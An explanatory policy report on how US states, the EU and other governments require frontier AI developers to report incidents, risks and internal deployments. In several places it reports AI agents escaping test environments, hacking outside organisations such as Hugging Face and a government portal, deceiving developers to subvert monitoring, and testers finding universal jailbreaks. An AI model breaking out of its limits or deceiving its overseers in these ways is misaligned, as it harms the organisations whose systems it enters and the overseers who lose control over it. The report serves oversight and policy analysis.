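# How Governments Obtain AI Safety Information and Work with AI Companies on Defence

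## Why do governments need information from AI developers, and what tools do they use to get it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and governments depend on those companies for most of what they know about the risks. Since 2023, legislators and officials have set up several ways to get this information: laws that require developers to report, government institutes that test models, international summits where companies make commitments, and partnerships in which companies give governments and operators of critical systems early access to powerful models for defence. Only the reporting laws are clearly binding, and most of them are new.

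### Basic terms

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many applications. Because "most capable" is hard to apply in a statute, several laws instead use the amount of computation used in training, often more than 10²⁶ operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, avoids any fixed number because the frontier keeps moving.

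An AI agent acts on its surroundings to achieve a goal, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. It usually consists of a model plus software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser. An evaluation tests what a model can do and where it is weak. Red teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers look for ways to break or misuse the model.

There is less agreement on the word "incident". Qiao and colleagues reserve it for events with consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, instead defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so breaches limits set by its operator, whether or not anyone outside is affected. ("Super intelligence",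 or SI, is the term US agencies have used for AI since autumn 2026.) A near miss is an event that stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an agent breaks out of a test environment, looks around another company's server and leaves without doing damage, that is a control incident under the American definition. Under a definition based on harm, it may not count as an incident, so a developer with a duty to report "incidents" may not have to report it.

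A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal data. AI models have become very good at finding these flaws in ordinary software. They also have weaknesses of their own, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards. Below, "vulnerabilities" means flaws in ordinary software unless the text says otherwise.

### What outsiders cannot see

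Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, so evidence accumulates whether or not the company cooperates. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside the company that built it produces no such evidence. Regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or what the company uses them for. Those uses can be important. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Companies also often run "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and they can give internal systems access to private code or the ability to start training runs.

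*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would want to know, including how long internal models run without a human steering them (seconds, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get the model to fool its own monitors. California's law already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify which facts about that use a summary must contain.

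Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. The contrast is fair, but it is less useful as a guide to policy because nuclear and drug regulators can refuse a licence, and the US government has so far declined to take that power over AI models.

Companies have reasons to withhold information from governments, and some of them are legitimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists commercial considerations among the main obstacles to sharing risk assessments. Charnock and colleagues warn that figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or alert rivals to a new training run well before release. If rivals learned that a company had shifted much of its computing power to internal research,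 they might do the same. A full description of the safeguards could also help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues think redacted summaries and confidential channels can address most of these concerns, but they concede that such measures don't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads.

Companies have a mixed record of disclosing information voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. By contrast, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two delays from 2026. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a government health-statistics portal, and then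 wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. These few cases cannot establish a rule, but they fit the commercial incentives, which encourage a company to share information when it gets something useful in return and to delay embarrassing news.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise predicts that voluntary sharing will probably prove insufficient as companies come to have more to lose from transparency. It also notes that technical expertise is concentrated in a few companies, which lack the government's knowledge of national security threats. For example, a developer may know that its model can design a certain attack but not know which hostile groups are looking for one.

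Governments therefore face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Disclosure rules are attractive because they restrict little and produce the missing evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy" for roughly these reasons. Disclosure also takes staff time and can expose secrets, so the case for it depends on whether someone in government can use the information.

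Better reporting by frontier developers would still leave governments without information about incidents involving models that people run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The company that released such a model cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so it cannot report these incidents.

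### Four kinds of information

Governments want to know about capabilities, safeguards, incidents and vulnerabilities. Different people need each of these, at different speeds.

Information about what a model can do is most useful before release. Security agencies need it to judge whether the model would help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon, and the operators of likely targets need time to prepare. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asks agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

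Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from doing harm, such as refusal training, monitoring, limits on what an agent may access, and protection against theft. Regulators and independent testers need to know whether these work. They can receive this information less often, every few months or after each major change to the model, but they need more detail, since a tester learns very little from a bare statement that monitoring exists.

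Information about an incident is needed within hours or days, first by the organisation whose systems an agent has entered, so that it can shut the agent out. Authorities need to know next. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while the New York and Illinois laws set 72 hours. Other developers need to know the cause, which may take weeks to find. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), include a warning against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Yet OpenAI admitted after the Australian breach that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. A law could address both concerns by allowing an incomplete first notice and requiring the full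 account later.

A vulnerability report has to reach the software's maintainers quickly, because an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw. Users then need the fix. The public should generally hear last, since publishing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers widely have the same abilities. Nobody knows how long this window will last. OpenAI sells advanced AI models, so it has an obvious interest in this argument, but the point about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

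### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who gives what to whom | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Frontier developers send incident reports and risk summaries to a state or EU authority, and publish a safety framework | Yes in California and the EU; in New York and Illinois from the start of 2027 |
| AI safety institutes | Developers give government testers access to models and safeguards, often before release; testers return their findings | No in the US, where companies sign agreements |
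| Summits and international networks | Companies make public safety commitments; governments compare methods and findings with each other | No |
| Defensive partnerships | Developers give governments and trusted partners early use of powerful models; participants pass software flaws to those who can fix them | No under Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing requirement |

The US federal position on incidents is hard to place in the last column. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called disclosure of incidents a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that the task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. Within about a week NIST, NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents, including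 one on notifying government, and described them all as voluntary. For now it is safer to treat the federal demand as strong pressure than as law.

Most countries have less than this. Qiao and colleagues examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This count would not include arrangements that governments keep confidential, but a reporting system is not much use if companies don't know about it.

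### Telling the public, the government or other companies

Public disclosure reaches the most people but gives the least detail. Charnock and colleagues argue that its main merit is leaving a record that outsiders can use to check later claims. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It finds that all nine call on developers to publish a safety framework, though companies may redact it to protect commercial secrets.

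A confidential report to government can disclose more than a public one because the company doesn't have to worry about rivals reading it. However, Kwon and Casper observe that the California and New York laws call for summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and provide no independent way to check them. Officials may therefore know more than the public but still have to rely on the company's word.

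Developers also share information with each other voluntarily, separately from mandatory incident reporting. In March 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. This can alert the companies best placed to block a new jailbreak. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared jailbreak collections and safety protocols, among other things, and that this has helped them improve their models' security, though this is the industry's account of its own work.

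Information that a company gives one of these audiences does not automatically reach the others. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry. NIST, NSA and CISA list contact with affected parties, notice to government and public disclosure as separate practices because each audience uses the information differently.

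### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **November 2023:** Governments meet in the United Kingdom for the AI Safety Summit.
- **May 2024:** Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments; CSIS counts 20 signatories.
- **2 August 2025:** The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models take effect.
- **29 September 2025:** California's governor signs Senate Bill 53, on transparency in frontier AI.
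- **April 2026:** Anthropic restricts the release of its Mythos model, which can find software vulnerabilities by the thousand. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explores government review of the most capable models before release.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary early access and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face.
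- **29 September 2026:** The White House presents an executive order and an industry accord on super intelligence, which Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the accord.
- **October 2026:** The Super Intelligence Force tells developers to disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that it then put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process.
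- **December 2026:** The New York and Illinois reporting laws are weeks from taking effect.

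## What must AI developers report under US state laws?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state, and to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The definitions are almost identical because New York and Illinois largely followed California. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, who receives the reports and whether anyone outside the company checks its claims.

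### From a vetoed bill to three laws

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), was the state's second attempt. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which among other requirements would have made developers able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened the expert group that wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and SB 53 was meant to turn its recommendations into law. A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as very light-touch, using transparency to hold developers accountable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

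New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than the version that became law. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before release, give them to the authorities and review them every year, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, cut these maximum fines by 90%. It is closer to California's law than the original was, though some provisions still differ, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

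Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed its bill on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the law's main addition as a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party.

### Who has to report

Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a section of state law, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A model trained with less computation falls outside the law however capable it is. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

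Every frontier developer must report incidents and publish a basic report on each new model. The heavier duties, such as the safety framework and the risk summaries, apply only to large developers, as do the fines for failing to report. A start-up that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law in all three states, but none of the laws sets a fine for that.

In California, a developer works out for itself whether the law applies. New York and Illinois also keep a register of developers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the state's law, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's main owners and three contact people who must answer the state's questions, and the state publishes a list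 of the companies that have filed. This requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to a licence, but it involves no safety test. A developer meets it by filing accurate information and paying its share of the office's costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

New York's law also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.

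### What developers must publish

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, review it at least once a year and follow it. In New York and Illinois, the framework must cover ten topics. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations the company then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risk that a model used internally evades the company's oversight.

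The state doesn't set the thresholds. But once a company has published its framework, the attorney general can fine it for failing to follow it, which makes the company's voluntary promises enforceable. This also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. New York's wording slightly weakens that incentive by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the framework to describe only how the developer "approaches" each topic.

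The second document is a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, due by the day of release. For smaller developers, it contains little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A company that already includes this information in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, meets the requirement. Illinois also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

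Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

From 2027, Illinois will require large developers to publish summaries of assessments made under their frameworks, but it won't require them to have a framework until 2028. This mismatch should matter little in practice, because California already requires a framework and New York will from January.

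### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

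A critical safety incident is then any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

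The first three categories require actual harm, which makes the definition much narrower than its name suggests. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category unless it led to a death or injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and spent a week inside another company's network, the incident would not fall under the third category unless someone was hurt.

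Only the fourth category can cover a warning sign that appears before any damage. The model must deceive the developer. Deceiving only a third party doesn't count, nor does deception in a test built to provoke it. The episode must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and an employee of the developer is the first to judge whether it does. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which caused no known deaths or injuries, were an early test of this definition.

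The definition of catastrophic risk also has three exclusions: information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### Deadlines and recipients

California's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York's reporting section, the State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), starts the 72 hours when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore cannot put off the deadline by keeping its investigation open. California's text has no such clause, so a company there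 has more room to argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident.

In all three states, a developer that finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The authority could be the police or a public safety agency, and does not have to be the office that takes ordinary reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
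|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
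| Who else may get the report | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Any other governmental entity | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
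| First yearly state report | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms in all three states must also record whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so the laws allow a quick, incomplete first notice without requiring the full account that should follow. New York could fix this without new legislation, since its office may consider requiring further information after an incident.

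Members of the public can report incidents through the same channels. The state must review what developers send but can choose whether to review the public's reports.

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may pass them to other parts of government, but none of the laws provides for sending them to other AI developers, who may need to know about a new kind of failure. The yearly state reports go to the governor and legislators and describe incidents only in anonymised, aggregated form. A lesson from an incident in January could easily take a year to be shared this way.

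The states may not hear from each other either. From January, a developer covered by all three laws would have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, while California might wait another 12 days. Only New York's law clearly lets its office pass a report to another state, because it allows transmission to any governmental entity. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have as a secure channel for this.

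A federal standard could replace some of these separate reports. Each law lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting. New York still requires a copy of every report sent to federal authorities. Illinois will designate a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore acquire legal force, because a developer that chooses to comply through it and then fails to meet it violates state law.

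### Summaries of risks from internal use

A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model until it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Lending a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deployment. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months, for example to write the code that trains its successor, without publishing a report on it.

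California filled part of this gap with a separate duty, set out in *SB 53* (GovBuddy). A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, even if no incident has occurred. The office must provide a confidential channel for the summaries and limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

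New York and Illinois adopted the same duty with small changes. New York's law expressly allows its office to forward the summaries to other government bodies. The forwarding clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries, so it is less clear whether a state official there could send an alarming summary to a federal security agency, for example.

The summaries are the most likely of these laws' requirements to give a government early warning of a danger. But their usefulness depends heavily on the companies. The duty covers "any assessment" of the risk, so the state sees a condensed version of whatever the developer chose to examine.

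### Whistleblowers and penalties

State officials have no general way to learn of incidents that developers fail to report, so they depend a good deal on employees. Illinois forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the state, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Developers cannot use contracts to prevent these disclosures. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

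Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. California has comparable protections in its Labor Code. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on general labour law. This is a weakness because the state will also depend on self-reporting.

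The fines are small for companies of this size. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives California's maximum as $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue a company needs to qualify as large. New York and Illinois allow fines of $3 million for repeat violations, or 0.6 per cent of that revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to recover these fines. A company probably has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit than from the fine.

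### What the states have set up so far

California's reporting duties have been in force for eleven months. The first official account of what they have produced will come from the Office of Emergency Services, which must report to the legislature and governor every year from 1 January 2027. Outsiders can already see whether a developer has published a framework or transparency report, but they cannot check whether it has filed incident reports or internal-use summaries, which are confidential.

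New York has been building its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) from scratch. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the appointment on 21 September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that James had chosen its leader, Cristy Phillips, and was still hiring staff. DIGIT will receive the reports and the new unit will bring the cases, so enforcement will depend on DIGIT passing information to the unit, although the law only requires DIGIT to consider doing so.

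Neither New York nor Illinois can enforce its reporting duties until January.

### The case for disclosure without prior approval

Supporters of these laws argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good technical rules for frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this case at length. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The evidence then informs later policy. If a state wrote a particular safety test into law, developers might still be running it years after it stopped being informative.

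New York's legislature gave a more practical reason. It found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. A common duty makes the documents easier to compare and stops a company from gaining an advantage by disclosing less than its rivals. It also adds little work for careful companies, which do most of this already.

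I find these arguments persuasive as a reason to start with disclosure.

They are a weaker reason to require only reporting. A transparency report can arrive on the day of release, and an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong. None of the three laws lets the office that receives the reports delay a release or withdraw a model. Spangler reports that Hochul suggested New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", much like the shutdown requirement that Newsom vetoed in 2024. This would probably take new legislation, since DIGIT's power to make rules covers carrying out the existing law and adding reporting or publication duties.

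### Who checks what the companies report?

Critics usually say these laws rely on trusting companies and require little verification. Kwon and Casper's complaint that regulators get summaries without the underlying test data applies to all three laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the reporting section of the state's law gives it no power to inspect a company, run its own tests or demand the raw results.

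Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a critical first step, but they accept much of this. They argue that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations that can test developers' claims, and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several choices remain open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

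Singer, one of the authors, also co-wrote the California report that SB 53 draws on. Another author, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also an author, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, is at OpenAI. Given these ties, the authors' concession that verification needs work is more telling than their support for the overall approach.

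The laws do contain some checks. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The attorney general would usually need evidence from inside the company to prove a violation, which again makes whistleblowers important. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so readers can see when a company has assessed itself, but they don't have to use outside evaluators.

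Illinois goes furthest, requiring large developers to hire an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

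However, this is a compliance audit, in which the auditor checks whether the company has substantially followed its own framework and met its publication duties. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the law from the one the auditor examines, so the audit covers it only indirectly, through the framework's provisions on identifying and responding to incidents.

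## What must AI developers report in the European Union and Asia?

The European Union asks frontier developers for more information than any US state does. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and those that have signed a voluntary code also send it a detailed risk report on each new model. China makes companies file information about a public AI service before launch and report many cybersecurity incidents within hours. South Korea asks for the results of safety work on very large models, and Japan mostly relies on cooperation.

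### Two reporting tracks in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A system is a product with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and it may run on a general-purpose model from another company.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. The provider, usually the developer, must report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, it must also tell national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover a wider range of models,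 risks and harms than any current US state law.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many uses of AI in employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure. Providers must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission.

One event could trigger both duties. If an AI system managing a power grid caused a blackout, its supplier would report to the national authority, and the developer of the underlying model might have to report to the AI Office. Investigators would probably need both reports, because the supplier knows how the system was connected to the grid and the developer knows how the model works.

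### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

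This definition is broader than the American definition of a critical safety incident. A single death is enough, whether or not anyone lost control of the model, and hiring software that unlawfully discriminated could qualify without injuring anyone. But the definition still requires harm, so it leaves out most near misses.

It also refers to systems, so it does not fit models well. The Commission has published a separate template for reporting incidents that involve models with systemic risk. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

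### Deadlines under the Code of Practice

Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines in its safety and security chapter. These closely follow the deadlines in Article 73, with one important addition.

| What the incident led to | Code of Practice (models) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
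|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Article 73 sets these periods as maximums and calls for a report as soon as the provider has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

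The five-day category matters most for frontier models. It requires a signatory to tell the AI Office if someone steals a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. The US state laws don't require a report in that case. The category also covers cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

The Code also requires the developer to update the AI Office at least every four weeks after its first report on a serious incident, until it has resolved the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause and describe any related patterns the developer has noticed, which can include near misses. A near miss on its own doesn't trigger a report.

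Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report. The provider must then investigate, and must not change the system in ways that could obscure the cause without first telling the authorities. Under both tracks, the company investigates the incident. GovAI criticises the EU regime for not requiring an independent external investigation.

### What signing the Code changes

The duty to report comes from the Act, so a company cannot avoid it by refusing to sign. Until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has adequate alternative means of complying. For example, it could argue that "without undue delay" allows more than five days after a cyberattack, but it would have to defend that position itself.

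OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other leading Western developers signed the Code when it opened. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission can take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives companies another reason to sign.

### What developers must document

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The documentation includes the model's design, training process and energy use. The AI Office can ask for it, but companies don't have to send it automatically.

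Developers of models with systemic risk must report more without being asked. They have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. A company usually plans its computing budget before a large training run, so the Commission can receive this notice before training ends. None of the three US state laws requires notice this early about an individual model.

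Signatories to the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office two documents:

- **A safety and security framework**, which explains how the company assesses and manages systemic risks. It is due within five business days of the company confirming it.
- **A model report**, due by the time the model goes on the market. The company must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must attach reports from external evaluators where these exist. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

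The AI Office receives a company's justification for releasing a model, while California's Office of Emergency Services receives only a summary of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. The Code also expects companies to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Article 55 puts the information companies give the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules, so outsiders usually see much less of it.

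### What the Commission can enforce now

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Act allows the Commission to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Corrective measures can include withdrawing a model from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with at most $3 million under the New York and Illinois laws.

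Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. They get no such delay for newer models.

The AI Office began using its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

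In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the office had found them insufficient. The office can demand the missing material and fine a company for withholding it, and no US state office that receives incident reports has a comparable power.

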